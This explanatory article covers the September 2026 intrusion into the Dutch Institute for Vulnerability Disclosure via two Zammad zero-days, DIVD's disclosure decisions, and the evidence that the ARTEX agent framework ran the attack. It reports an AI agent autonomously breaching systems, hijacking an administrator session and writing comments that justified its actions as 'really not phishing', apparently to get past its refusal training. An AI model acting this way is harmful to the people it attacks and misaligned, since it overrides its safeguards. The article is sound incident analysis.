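# The September 2026 breach of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure and the claim that an autonomous AI agent carried it out

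## DIVD, its helpdesk software and the terms of the case

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a non-profit organisation whose volunteers look for security flaws in software and warn the people who can fix them. On 21 September 2026, intruders broke into DIVD's network through two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, its helpdesk program. A week later, DIVD said it had seen an AI agent deciding each next step itself, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). It is still unclear how much of the attack a person directed.

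### The institute and its work

Victor Gevers, Astrid Oosenbrug and Chris van 't Hof registered DIVD as a foundation on 26 September 2019, according to DIVD's *We are the safe-keepers of the digital world*. Gevers was a hacker who had spent twenty years scanning the internet and warning strangers about what he found. Oosenbrug came from politics, and van 't Hof, a writer and researcher, now directs the institute. DIVD's first case, in January 2020, concerned products of Citrix, which makes software for connecting to office networks remotely. DIVD alerted 546 potential victims in the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board later investigated the breaches that came through Citrix software. One of its main conclusions, which van 't Hof (2022) quotes in *DIVD is changing*, was that volunteer researchers "play a crucial role in incident response".

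When a software flaw becomes known, DIVD's researchers usually write a test that recognises affected systems from outside, scan the internet with it, and email the owners of the systems that match. Each email describes the flaw, where DIVD found it and how to reduce the risk, according to DIVD's *How we work towards a more safe digital world*. Nobody orders or pays for these scans. They are also legally delicate because they involve probing other people's computers without permission. DIVD argues in *A watchful eye in the digital world* that Dutch case law permits minor hacks that prevent more damaging ones, provided they meet a need of society by appropriate methods. It adds that the Dutch public prosecution service and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) endorse its approach.

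DIVD calls itself a "volunteer fire brigade of the internet". At the end of 2025 it had 172 volunteers, eight more than a year earlier, most of whom have day jobs in security. DIVD wrote in its 2025 annual report that a three-year government subsidy had run out with nothing to replace it, and that the few managers who had received some pay would work for free from January 2026. In the same report, DIVD described how it protects its own systems: an IT department that grew from 9 people to 50 in a year, a new team to monitor the network, monthly software updates, and a group of volunteers who look for weaknesses in those systems.

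The case table published by DIVD's incident response team adds up to 200 cases and about 1.43 million notified internet addresses between 2020 and the autumn of 2026. The yearly totals vary widely, with 509,098 addresses in 2024, 90,304 in 2025 and only 4,033 in 2026 up to about the time of the breach. DIVD says in its annual report that government bodies such as the NCSC have adopted its methods, and that it now adds value through harder analyses. The counts call for some caution because the annual report and the table differ. For 2025, the report lists 18 cases and 46,405 notifications, while the table lists 28 cases and 90,304. The report's figure for stolen login details that year, 1,568,436,120, is exactly ten times the table's, which looks like an extra or missing digit in one of the two.

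DIVD also finds new flaws and handles those that outside researchers report to it. For this purpose it became a CVE Numbering Authority in February 2022 (DIVD, 2022). CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is an international catalogue of publicly known flaws. The American non-profit MITRE runs the programme with sponsorship from the US government, and hundreds of organisations worldwide may assign CVE numbers, each within its own field. DIVD may assign them to flaws that its own people discover or that others bring to it for disclosure, so long as no other authority covers the software. Of the 70 such cases it processed in 2025, 47 concerned energy, including car chargers and the online portals through which owners manage their solar panels.

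### Why such a body is a target

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a serious flaw normally keeps quiet about it while the maker builds a fix. During that time, somebody holds a description of an unfixed flaw. DIVD's *CVE Numbering Authority* gives makers about 60 days to repair software and 90 days for hardware, counted from the day they acknowledge the report. A maker who never answers gets 30 more days. After a fix appears, DIVD usually waits another six to twelve months before publishing full technical details, because they also help attackers.

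The wait can be much longer than expected under the rules. DIVD kept a case on six flaws in Enphase solar equipment open for 841 days, and ten other cases were open when it logged the September breach. A case can be open even after the flaw is fixed, but some flaws are never fixed. Schneider Electric, for example, declined to fix four flaws in a car charger it no longer sells.

In July 2021, criminals showed how much an attacker could do with such knowledge when they spread ransomware through the management software of the American company Kaseya. DIVD's researchers had already found and reported the flaw, but Kaseya had not fixed it in time, according to HSD Foundation's *The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is Doing Good* (2021). Since then, the time defenders have to respond has shrunk. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 details of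 one flaw leaked a day early. According to the security company Akamai, attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew there was anything to patch. Hackaday's writer adds that, with AI tools, attackers can now turn published details into a working attack in hours.

DIVD's files are also valuable because they include the contact details of researchers who report flaws, and of people and organisations that DIVD has warned. A list of those warned is in effect a list of systems that were recently vulnerable, some of which surely still are. It would help a fraudster write a convincing false warning in DIVD's name. Police forces also give DIVD large sets of stolen usernames and partly blacked-out passwords so that it can notify the victims.

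Zammad's makers describe it as a web-based, open-source program for customer support that gathers messages from email, chat, telephone and social media. Because it is open source, anyone may read and reuse its code, which a foundation owns and the German company Zammad GmbH develops. Each enquiry becomes a *ticket*, a file that holds the whole exchange and any attachments, and staff can assign tickets to one another until someone has dealt with them. In *Your Helpdesk Solution*, the company advertises a page of contact details for every customer and a search that covers both tickets and attachments and can go through 40 gigabytes in under three seconds. These features are as convenient for an intruder as they are for staff.

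A helpdesk also has to be reachable from the internet. Outsiders write to it, and DIVD's volunteers, who by its own account mostly see each other only online, have no shared office where they could read the messages. An organisation can put the staff login behind an extra barrier, but the public side has to stay open and accept text and files from unvetted people. DIVD asks people to report flaws by email, the kind of message a ticketing system files.

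### The security terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do something the owner never meant to allow. In 2025 DIVD disclosed one in the online portal of Growatt, a maker of solar equipment. The portal lacked a permission check, so anyone with a free installer's account could transfer a stranger's solar installation to themselves.

DIVD uses *zero-day* for any flaw that is unknown to the public and has no fix, including those its own researchers find. In news about attacks, the word usually has the stricter meaning of a flaw that somebody exploits before the maker knows of it or has a fix. The two Zammad flaws were zero-days in this strict sense, as were two in an Ivanti program that employers use to manage their staff's phones. Intruders exploited the Ivanti flaws before the company released fixes on 29 January 2026. At the Dutch Data Protection Authority,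 they accessed employees' names, business email addresses and telephone numbers, according to The Hacker News' *Dutch Authorities Confirm Ivanti Zero-Day Exploit Exposed Employee Contact Data* (2026). DIVD reported its own breach to the same authority eight months later. Updating promptly, the standard advice to computer users, does not help against a zero-day because there is no update to install.

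One of the Ivanti flaws has the *CVE number* CVE-2026-1281, which consists of the catalogue's name, a year and a serial number. Two people who quote it can be sure that they mean the same flaw, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is. The *CVSS score* (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) grades severity on a scale that goes up to 10. Both Ivanti flaws scored 9.8. In an advisory on Microsoft's products, NCSC (2026) lists a flaw at 8.1 that gives an attacker extra rights and another at 6.5 that exposes sensitive data. The score grades only the flaw, so a high score isn't evidence of who or what exploited it.

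*Remote code execution* means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on a computer over a network. In one of DIVD's 2024 cases, involving the common printing program CUPS, a remote attacker could replace a real printer with a false one, and their commands would run when somebody printed a document. Remote code execution is among the worst things a flaw can permit, especially when the attacker does not need to log in first.

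Commands that arrive in this way usually run with the limited rights of the program that let them in. *Root* is the account on a Linux or Unix machine that can read, change or delete anything on it. DIVD's list also includes two models of Zyxel network storage box, a device that households and small firms use for backups, on which strangers could become root. Moving from lesser rights to greater ones is called *privilege escalation*. In DIVD's case, one Zammad flaw gave remote code execution without a login, and the other let an attacker go from Zammad's own limited account to root.

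*Post-exploitation* covers everything an intruder does after first getting into a network, such as gaining more rights, moving to other machines and copying data. *Network segmentation* defends against this by dividing the network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. A café does this when it keeps its customers' wifi separate from the till. DIVD credited segmentation and its staff's quick work with limiting the damage in September.

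### Agent, script and assisted person

An *AI agent* is a program that runs a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop. A person supplies a goal. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a page, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to pick the next action, and the loop continues until the model reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this ability to run in loops among the recent advances that made AI useful for cyberattacks.

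Freeing space on a full laptop disk shows how an agent differs from older ways of working. A *fixed script* follows steps a programmer wrote in advance: it empties the bin, deletes temporary files more than a month old, and ends, whether or not there is now enough space. A person with a chatbot asks what usually fills a disk, reads the answer, looks at the folders and decides whether the holiday videos can go. An agent with the goal "free 20 gigabytes" lists the folders, finds that the videos take up the most room, checks them for duplicates, deletes some, measures again and turns to the next folder, without anyone telling it to look at the videos or approving the deletion.

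| | Who or what picks the next step | When | After an unexpected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The programmer | Before the run | The script stops, or carries on as written |
| Person with a chatbot | The person, with the model's advice | During the run | The person thinks again |
| AI agent | The language model | During the run | The model picks another action |

In practice, the categories of script, agent and human operator overlap. A good script has different steps for a login that works and one that fails, so from outside it can appear to adapt. An agent may write a script and run it as a single action. A person may approve an agent's every step, or step in only when it gets stuck. Scripts are also fast and people also adapt, so neither speed nor adaptation alone is enough to identify an agent.

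In the DIVD case, *autonomy* means that the agent chooses its own steps, with no person deciding anything between the goal and the result. The agent does not have to choose the goal. Somebody, the *operator*, starts the agent and normally gives it a target, so a human criminal can be fully responsible for a fully autonomous attack. The operator does not have to build the agent either, because ready-made packages for such attacks, known as agentic offensive frameworks, are in circulation. *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that DIVD has named one of them, ARTEX, as the software used against it.

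Attacks that fit the strict description are still a small part of the public record. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue, lists 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected use of AI between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The catalogue covers only published reports, and it rates the evidence for AI use as confirmed in only about half of the 289. For years, attackers mostly used AI to write code or phishing emails or to automate single tasks, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described an intrusion that an agent system ran from start to finish, with tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

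## What happened and what DIVD published, September to November 2026

### Entry, discovery and the first post

The intruders entered DIVD's network through its Zammad helpdesk on Monday, 21 September 2026. Help Net Security and Xataka's *La IA está rompiendo todas las barreras de la ciberseguridad*, a Spanish article from early October, both give that date. DIVD noticed the intrusion the next day and blocked access to the systems in its data centre. It also opened a case file, DIVD-2026-00014, dated 22 September in its public list of cases. The case is titled "When, not if..." and concerns DIVD itself, whereas DIVD's cases normally concern a flaw in somebody else's product or a batch of stolen logins.

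Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, says DIVD detected the attack on 24 September, two days later than DIVD's own date. DIVD's date is more likely to be right. DIVD made its first public statement on the 24th, and by then it had already reported the breach to two authorities and talked to the police, which would be a lot to do on the day of discovery. Press reports of its November account also put the length of the intrusion at about 22 hours, which fits a start on the 21st and a discovery on the 22nd.

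The two authorities were the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which supervises the handling of personal data, and the National Cyber Security Centre. European data protection law generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data, and allows it to send the details later. DIVD met that deadline. Its dealings with the police are less clear. Help Net Security wrote that DIVD discussed its options with the police, while Clubic's *Une IA autonome s’introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité*, a French article from about the end of September, lists the police among the bodies DIVD alerted. Neither account describes a formal criminal complaint.

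DIVD published its first post about the breach, "It was a matter of when, not if...", on 24 September, according to its dated index of posts. In it, DIVD announced the hack and the investigation and, as quoted by Xataka, attributed the attack to an AI able to act by itself. DIVD did not name the program through which the intruders got in.

DIVD probably knew by then. A second case file, DIVD-2026-00015, is also dated 24 September and is titled "Vulnerabilities in Zammad during investigation of case DIVD-2026-00014". DIVD sometimes dates a case from the start of the work and numbers it later. A case on Mendix applications, for example, has a 2026 number and a starting date in October 2025. So 24 September was probably the day work on the Zammad flaws began, and the title may have been written later. Both files were still open in mid-November.

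### The updates of 28 and 30 September

On Monday, 28 September, DIVD published an update that called the attack "loud and very very messy" and described an agent that seemed to decide each step for itself. The update still did not name the affected product. According to Clubic, DIVD was keeping the affected system and the flaw secret to avoid exposing other possible victims.

DIVD named Zammad on Wednesday, 30 September, in a LinkedIn update that Muncaster quotes. With help from Merlon Security, the Dutch company it had brought in to investigate, DIVD had established that the intruders used two zero-days. DIVD said the intruders combined them to go from no access to root on the helpdesk machine within seconds. From there they reached other services, read data and copied some of it out.

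DIVD added that it had stopped the intruders from going deeper into its network, but too late to prevent all damage. It was still following up signs of compromise, and wrote that "until we can prove otherwise we assume breach". In security work, this means treating a system as compromised until there is evidence that it is not. It was a working assumption, not a finding that the intruders had reached every system. As of 30 September, DIVD had not published what they took.

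### The two Zammad flaws

| | CVE-2026-102489 | CVE-2026-102490 |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Remote code execution, no login needed | Local privilege escalation, from Zammad's own account to root |
| Affected versions | 6.3.0 to 6.5.4 | All versions at the time, including the newest test release |
| Zammad 7.0.0 to 7.1.3 | Not exploitable | Affected |
| Fix on 1 October 2026 | None | None |

Muncaster and Xataka both give the two flaws a severity of 9.4 out of 10 when used together, a figure Xataka takes from DIVD's own vulnerability catalogue. A joint score makes sense because the first flaw gives an outsider initial access to the machine, and the second turns that access into full control.

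Zammad released version 6.5.4 together with 7.0.1 as a security update for users who could not yet move to version 7. Administrators who installed 6.5.4 were still open to the first flaw, which did not affect version 7. Version 7 had been available for more than six months before the breach. Zammad's *ZAA-2026-04* (2026), an advisory on an unrelated flaw of medium severity, lists 7.0.0 as one of two corrected versions on 4 March.

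Version 7 was safe from the first flaw, CVE-2026-102489, partly by luck. Help Net Security lists the flaw as unfixed and attributes the protection to "environment conditions", meaning the surroundings in which the program runs. Upgrading to version 7 therefore blocked the flaw even if nobody knew about it. The upgrade closed the known way in from the internet but left open the route from Zammad's account to root, so an intruder who found another way in could still take over the machine.

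Neither flaw had been fixed by 1 October, although Zammad GmbH was working on both. The press reports of that week came too early to give a date for the fixes. Zammad posted the last security advisory on its own website on 8 April 2026 and has since published them on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code.

### How DIVD warned other users

After DIVD and Merlon Security identified the flaws, DIVD told Zammad's maker. It then searched the internet for vulnerable Zammad installations and began to notify their owners, as it does in its ordinary cases. Such a warning normally goes only to the owner, according to DIVD's *We report vulnerabilities to prevent issues*. If DIVD cannot reach an owner directly, it can go through the hosting provider or a national response team.

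A private warning is valuable while there is no fix because it alerts people at risk without informing anyone else. But it reaches only those DIVD can find. A scan shows an internet address and a program. It can take days to identify someone who reads their email and has the authority to switch off a helpdesk, and some owners never answer.

In its public update of 30 September, DIVD advised all Zammad users to upgrade to version 7 or take the program offline. It also published *indicators of compromise* (traces that this attack leaves behind) and a small program that administrators could use to search their log files for them. Upgrading does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so users who upgraded without checking for these traces could have left an attacker in control of the machine.

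The advice mattered most to organisations that run their own copy of Zammad. The company also sells Zammad as a hosted service. When it released the 7.0.1 and 6.5.4 updates, it patched the hosted customers' systems itself and asked only the others to act. Self-hosting is one of the attractions of open-source software, particularly for organisations that don't want a supplier to hold their correspondence, but each of them has to see the warning and act on it.

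### The full account of 25 November

DIVD published its complete account on 25 November, 65 days after the entry, under the title "Full disclosure, especially when it is us...". In its index of posts, DIVD usually uses "full disclosure" for publications about flaws in other people's products, such as a web portal of the solar equipment maker Sungrow in August and Mennekes charging stations in July.

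The post came 62 days after the starting date of the Zammad case, close to the 60 days or so that DIVD normally gives a software maker to repair a flaw. The match may be a coincidence, since a two-month forensic investigation is not unusual.

The November account went well beyond the September posts. Lahousse reports that DIVD named ARTEX as the attack software. Press reports of the account also include Merlon Security's more cautious view of how independently ARTEX had acted. They mention an unread alert and outdated software, neither of which appeared in the early October reports.

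DIVD's disclosure drew a large audience because of its timing. According to Lahousse, the British, German, Swiss and Italian cyber security authorities all warned in the week of 21 to 27 November of attacks carried out mostly by AI agents. Cases with a named victim were rarer. On 23 November the security company NVISO described a *backdoor*, a hidden means of getting back into a system, that it had found at an organisation in Belgium. NVISO attributed the backdoor to ARTEX but did not name the organisation, whereas DIVD named both the software and itself as the victim.

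In *Artex*, a French article of 27 November, Marchive (2026) called DIVD's account a valuable look at what to expect. The article's summary is more guarded than its headline, stating that the institute "seems" to have experienced an attack with one of the new frameworks. The summary also wrongly places the institute in Denmark.

### What the intruders took

In early October, the only people publicly known to be affected were DIVD's own. The intruders had taken volunteers' email addresses, and DIVD warned on its incident page, which Xataka quotes, that this made it easier to impersonate someone from the institute. DIVD's messages usually go to people who have never heard from the sender before, so knowing a real volunteer's name and email address would help an impostor seem genuine.

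The November figures are much larger and vary by source. Most press reports give more than 4,000 email addresses, 34 telephone numbers, three home addresses and some data about vulnerabilities, most of it out of date. Touil (2026), in *DIVD Breach Exposed 15,409 Emails From Its CSIRT Ticket System*, reports almost four times as many email addresses. The CSIRT (computer security incident response team) is the part of DIVD that handles its cases and sends its warnings.

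Both numbers could be correct. The larger one may include duplicates, since the same person could appear in dozens of tickets. It could also cover every address the intruders could see, while the smaller one covers only those they can be shown to have copied. Touil's headline uses "emails" and the summary uses "email addresses", so a count of messages may have been mistaken for a count of people. These are guesses, and the difference remains unresolved. It is safer to use the lower figure as a minimum and to treat 15,409 as a possible upper figure for addresses exposed.

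Either number means that the breach mainly affected people outside DIVD. DIVD counted 172 volunteers and another 40 who had left during 2025. If the intruders took one address for each of these 212 people, about 95% of the 4,000 addresses belong to others. Because the addresses came from the response team's tickets, they are likely to include those of researchers who had reported flaws, staff of software makers, and system owners whom DIVD had warned. The October warning was about criminals posing as DIVD, who would also know whom to write to if they had the larger list.

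DIVD's *Privacy Policy* lists the personal data that its investigations may involve, including names, home and email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses, locations and passwords, some of them scrambled. The November reports mention contact details from that list but no passwords. They also do not mention the collections of stolen logins that police forces pass to DIVD. Those collections run to hundreds of millions of entries, and their theft would have turned a modest leak into a very large one. The data reported stolen looks like the contents of a helpdesk, which is consistent with DIVD's statement that network segmentation limited the damage.

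The vulnerability data is the hardest part to judge from outside. "Mostly outdated" is only partly reassuring, because even an old description of a flaw is useful to an attacker until the owners of the affected systems repair them. The seriousness of the loss depends on the data that was not outdated, and a single usable description of an unfixed flaw could matter far more than the 34 telephone numbers.

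Two months before the breach, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied authorities advised software suppliers to keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support channels, partly because mixing them could lead to "accidental disclosure", according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The authorities were thinking of support staff who overlook or mishandle a report. Although DIVD is not a supplier and its tickets went to specialists, it kept correspondence about vulnerabilities in a program built for customer support, and the intruders came in through that program.

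### Whether DIVD should have named Zammad before a fix

DIVD withheld Zammad's name for six days after its first post, then published it while both flaws were still unpatched. Both the delay and the decision to publish before a fix had drawbacks.

While the name was secret, Zammad users whom DIVD had not yet reached had no reason to check their systems. At least one attacker already had a working method, so secrecy could protect these users only from other attackers. But the six days gave DIVD time to inform the maker, look for exposed installations and begin warning their owners before others started looking for the same machines.

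After publication, every user could learn of the danger, but so could every criminal. Knowing the product, the affected versions and the class of flaw gives anyone a useful start on finding it independently, and with AI tools the remaining work can take only hours. Users had no fix to install in that time. They could take their helpdesk offline, which for many organisations would leave customers or citizens unable to reach them, or make the larger upgrade to version 7. Zammad had kept issuing fixes for 6.5 because some users could not upgrade yet.

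DIVD had published a warning ahead of a fix before, under very different circumstances. Tweakers' *Hackerscollectief DIVD waarschuwt voor het eerst voor bug zonder oplossing* describes its first official product warning, which concerned SicommNet Basec, a tender management system used by American public bodies. Jesse Meijer, a hacker affiliated with DIVD, found serious flaws in it in December 2021 and contacted the company two months later. The company left phone calls, emails and LinkedIn messages unanswered for years, and CISA had no more success. DIVD then advised against using the product and told existing users to regard their data as compromised. The warning did not show how to exploit the flaws.

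DIVD waited more than three years with SicommNet but about a week with Zammad, because it had evidence on its own servers that Zammad had been exploited. With SicommNet it had a reasonable suspicion, which Frank Breedijk of DIVD expressed when he said it would surprise him if nobody had abused the flaws yet. Zammad GmbH's conduct cannot explain the shorter wait, since the company responded and started work.

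That seems a good enough reason. The normal waiting period is meant to keep a flaw from attackers until users can defend themselves, but here an attacker already had it and users had a partial defence. The argument would be much weaker if version 7 had been equally open to the first flaw, because DIVD could then only have advised users to switch the helpdesk off. It is also weaker for organisations tied to version 6.5, which bore most of the added risk. Whether six days was the right interval is harder to judge without knowing how many other Zammad users the attackers hit before 30 September and how many users new attackers targeted afterwards.

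DIVD usually acts as an intermediary between the person who finds a flaw and the company that has to repair it, and decides when to publish with some distance from both. This time it was also the victim, so it had a stake in the decision. It had an interest in explaining how the intruders got in, and two previously unknown flaws in another company's product were a more comfortable explanation than its own shortcomings. There is no sign that DIVD chose its date for that reason, and it did go to the maker and the owners first.

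### Publishing in the middle of an investigation

DIVD also chose to announce the breach within two days of discovering it, long before it knew what the intruders had taken. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck praised the institute for its openness. DIVD had a strong reason to be open, because it tells other organisations about their security weaknesses and asks them to respond quickly and honestly. An early announcement also warns people while the stolen information is fresh, and can help other victims recognise the same attack in their own systems.

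Two other organisations differed in how quickly they published accounts of their own security failures in 2026. Hugging Face, the AI company that an agent system attacked in July, published its statement in the same week it detected the intrusion. According to OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it was still working out whether the attack had affected customer or partner data, and promised to contact them directly if so. CISA learned from a reporter on 15 May that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository, and published an explanation eight weeks later, on 9 July.

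Guillaume Valadon, the researcher who found the keys, had sent nine emails about them without getting an answer. In CISA's account, officials wrote that their channels for receiving such reports were poorly defined and that they had no plan for this type of incident, so they had to write one while it was going on. Valadon praised the account: "Most organizations bury this kind of incident." DIVD published quick notices in September and a long self-examination in November.

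The quick notices were incomplete in ways readers could not see. Someone who had once reported a flaw to DIVD would have learned from the October coverage that the intruders took volunteers' addresses, and might reasonably have concluded that they were not affected themselves. The November figures show that they may well have been. The same coverage described an attack using two zero-days and a very fast AI, which few small organisations could hope to keep out. The unread alert and the outdated software, which make the breach look more preventable, came to light eight weeks later.

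Early statements can also help the attackers. In its update of 28 September, DIVD said the agent had explained itself so much in its comments that the investigators' work became a lot easier. That information could help defenders elsewhere, but it also gave whoever was running the agent a reason to make it leave less evidence.

In its first statement, two days into the investigation, DIVD attributed the attack to an AI acting by itself. It gave its reasons on 28 September, and by early October newspapers and technology sites in several countries had repeated the claim. Merlon Security's reservations became public with the full account on 25 November, two months after DIVD first made the claim.

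## DIVD's case that an AI agent chose its own steps

In September, DIVD described behaviour that its staff had found in the logs and the intruders' scripts, and concluded that an AI agent was at work. In November, it added counts, timings and the name of a program. Most of these additions appear in WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), a Dutch news article about the November account.

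| Date in 2026 | What DIVD said about the agent |
|---|---|
| 24 September | The intruders' way of working pointed to an AI able to act alone |
| 28 September | The agent chose a new step after every action, very fast and with "sloppy logic"; it spoiled one of its own attacks and explained itself at length in comments |
| 30 September | The intruders reached root "in seconds, due to the agentic part of this hack" |
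| By early October | Notes in the scripts justified the agent's actions |
| 25 November | The attack software was ARTEX, with an unknown language model; the agent wrote 990 scripts |

DIVD's confidence varied from one statement to the next. On 28 September it wrote "We could see the agent working automated", as if it had watched this happen. A few days later, in a statement that Infosecurity Magazine quoted, it said more cautiously that the notes in the scripts supported "our assessment" of an agentic attack. It added that it could not share more without interfering with the investigation, so outsiders had to take the September claim largely on trust.

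### Quick steps that responded to results

DIVD's central observation about the tool was that "after every action it decided the next step itself", which is what distinguishes an agent from a script. According to Clubic, the traces pointed to a tool that tried something, examined the effect, and then either changed technique or went further into a lead that was producing results. A fixed script can do this only where its programmer foresaw the result. If a command fails with an unusual error and the next command deals with exactly that error, a person or a program has read the error message.

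DIVD thought that no person had read the output because the next step came too quickly for a human intruder, who has to read, think and type. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured this difference in some of the attacks it investigated. Lahousse reports that the median time between commands was 23.9 seconds when people were attacking and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over.

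An intruder that repeatedly adapts to surprises within a second or two is probably a program that uses a language model. Neither speed nor adaptation is enough evidence alone, since a script can be fast and a person can adapt. The argument therefore depends on many steps having been both quick and responsive, and neither Clubic nor Help Net Security gives an example of one.

The November account included a figure for the agent's speed. WATTBA reports that when an administrator logged in to Zammad, the agent took over that person's session within 1.3 seconds. A session is the period during which a website treats a visitor as logged in, so whoever takes it over can act as the administrator. The figure made the article's headline, but it is weaker evidence that an agent chose its own steps than it looks, since a simple program waiting for a login could react just as fast.

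The number of scripts is better evidence. WATTBA reports that the agent wrote 990 of them, each a small program for a single task, in the roughly 26 hours that the intruders were inside. DIVD thought a person would have written a few dozen at most. That averages one script every 95 seconds, or one every 80 seconds if the intrusion lasted about 22 hours, as other press reports say.

Few people could write working code at that rate for an hour, let alone overnight. Even someone who only read and approved the scripts would have had to get through one every minute and a half for more than a day. The count is evidence that an AI wrote the scripts and that nobody checked them one by one. But the rate is an average, so the scripts may have come in bursts with long pauses between them, and a person could have stepped in during the pauses.

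### An attack that spoiled itself

On 28 September DIVD wrote that the agent had done "some pretty dumb things", such as "polluting its own MITM attack with password spraying". In a *man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack*, the attacker gets between two communicating parties, such as a user and a login page, and reads or changes what passes between them. In *password spraying*, the attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts.

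Clubic explains that the many login attempts disrupted the interception already under way. The word "polluting" suggests that the agent's own guesses got mixed up with the genuine logins it was trying to capture. Either attack would have made sense alone, but a burst of failed logins attracts attention, and an interception works best when nobody notices anything unusual.

DIVD joked that the agent seemed to have "skipped a few steps on its learning curve". According to Clubic, DIVD suspected that the agent was poorly trained or configured for this kind of operation. Both explanations are plausible given how agents work. At each turn, the model picks an action that looks promising based on the text available to it. A weak model may fail to connect a new idea with something it began an hour earlier. A good model may make the same mistake if the surrounding software passes on only part of the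 record, or if several agents work in parallel without information about each other's actions. A person who had just set up an interception would be more likely to remember it.

The November account made this suspicion more concrete. ARTEX's operator supplies the language model, so poor training would reflect the operator's choice of model, and poor configuration would reflect how the operator set up the software. A cheap or badly instructed model could explain both the pace and the blunders. Neither choosing a model nor setting up the software requires much skill. According to WATTBA, Earth Grob, head of Merlon Security, says any motivated amateur can now carry out such attacks. Lahousse reports that the German cyber security authority BSI warned on 26 November that frameworks of this kind can attack largely on their own, even with freely available models.

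People also make mistakes, so the errors prove little on their own, but their contrast with the intruders' successes is more informative. The intruders used two unknown flaws to gain full control of a server, then made a mistake that a moderately careful beginner might have avoided. Language models often have this uneven mix of abilities, but the same mix would also appear if a skilled person did one part of the attack and somebody or something less skilled did the rest.

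Later reports about ARTEX describe similar behaviour. Google's researchers considered the use of such frameworks unsophisticated but effective, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The Dutch security company Eye Security found that when a website gives an ARTEX agent an ordinary refusal, the agent tends to keep trying, which would make an attack noisy. DIVD had called the attack on it "loud" and "messy" in September, before most of these reports came out, so it did not simply borrow the description.

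### Notes that justified the attack

The intruders' scripts were full of comments, which are lines that the computer ignores and that explain the code to human readers. In the statement that Infosecurity Magazine quoted, DIVD said some of the comments explained why the agent's action was "okay and really not phishing", and that a human attacker "wouldn't bother with" such explanations. Phishing means tricking people into giving away their login details, usually with a false message or web page.

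Human attackers have little reason to explain their scripts in comments. They already know what a script is for and don't need to persuade anyone that it is acceptable. Comments also take time to write and help investigators if they find the script, as DIVD said the comments in this case did. Like DIVD, Trent (2026) writes in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* that human attackers rarely document their intentions this way, while agents do so by default. He cites the security company Sysdig's investigation of the JadePuffer ransomware operation, in which the scripts explained why the agent was going after some databases before others. Sysdig's researchers called this habit a reflex of code written by language models and said it almost never appears in human-written malware at that density or in that tone.

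Language models write such comments for several reasons. They learn to program from large amounts of published code, including tutorials that explain nearly every line. Their developers then train them to give answers that users find clear and helpful. An agent also rereads much of what it has written before it picks the next action, so an explanation in a script can serve as a working note.

The line about phishing probably has a more specific cause. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with crimes such as phishing. A model whose task comes close to something it should refuse may write out why this case is different and then carry on, which would explain why the script contains a reply to an objection no human reader had raised. The makers of such frameworks say they are for authorised tests, and the operator may have encouraged this reasoning by presenting the attack as one.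 Intercepting logins looks a lot like phishing, so the note may well have accompanied that part of the attack.

Investigators have drawn on similar evidence in other cases. Google intercepted an attack script and concluded that criminals had probably developed it with the help of an AI model. *Voor het eerst*, a Dutch article from ID.nl, lists the signs of AI authorship: long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and a severity score that the model had made up.

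Symantec, another security company, saw the change during a single break-in at an American retailer in September 2026. According to its report *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, the attackers first typed commands by hand, with spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every harmful program they tried to install. The next day, they spent almost two hours submitting long, error-free scripts, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning.

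Google and Symantec used the comments to judge who or what had written the code. DIVD went further and used them to support a claim about who was choosing the steps. The comments fit that claim, especially those that discuss whether an action is acceptable. But a chatbot can write similar comments in a script that a person requests and then runs, so DIVD's conclusion also depends on the evidence of pace and adaptation.

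### The identification of ARTEX

In September DIVD referred only to "the agent". In November, according to WATTBA, DIVD said the attacker had used ARTEX, and that it was not known which language model the attacker had connected to it.

WATTBA does not give DIVD's grounds for the identification or indicate how sure DIVD was. The article attributes the statement to DIVD alone, although DIVD and Merlon Security published the reconstruction together. DIVD's original statement may have included a "probably" that the article left out, so the article's flat wording does not show how confident DIVD was.

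The timing makes the identification plausible. Help Net Security reports that a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026, 57 days before the breach, and Microsoft has traced attackers' use of it back to August. Investigators could also compare their evidence with the code, which was public until the author closed the project some time after 7 October. By then other users had made more than 12,000 copies. Eye Security found a distinctive Chinese text in the program that an investigator could recognise.

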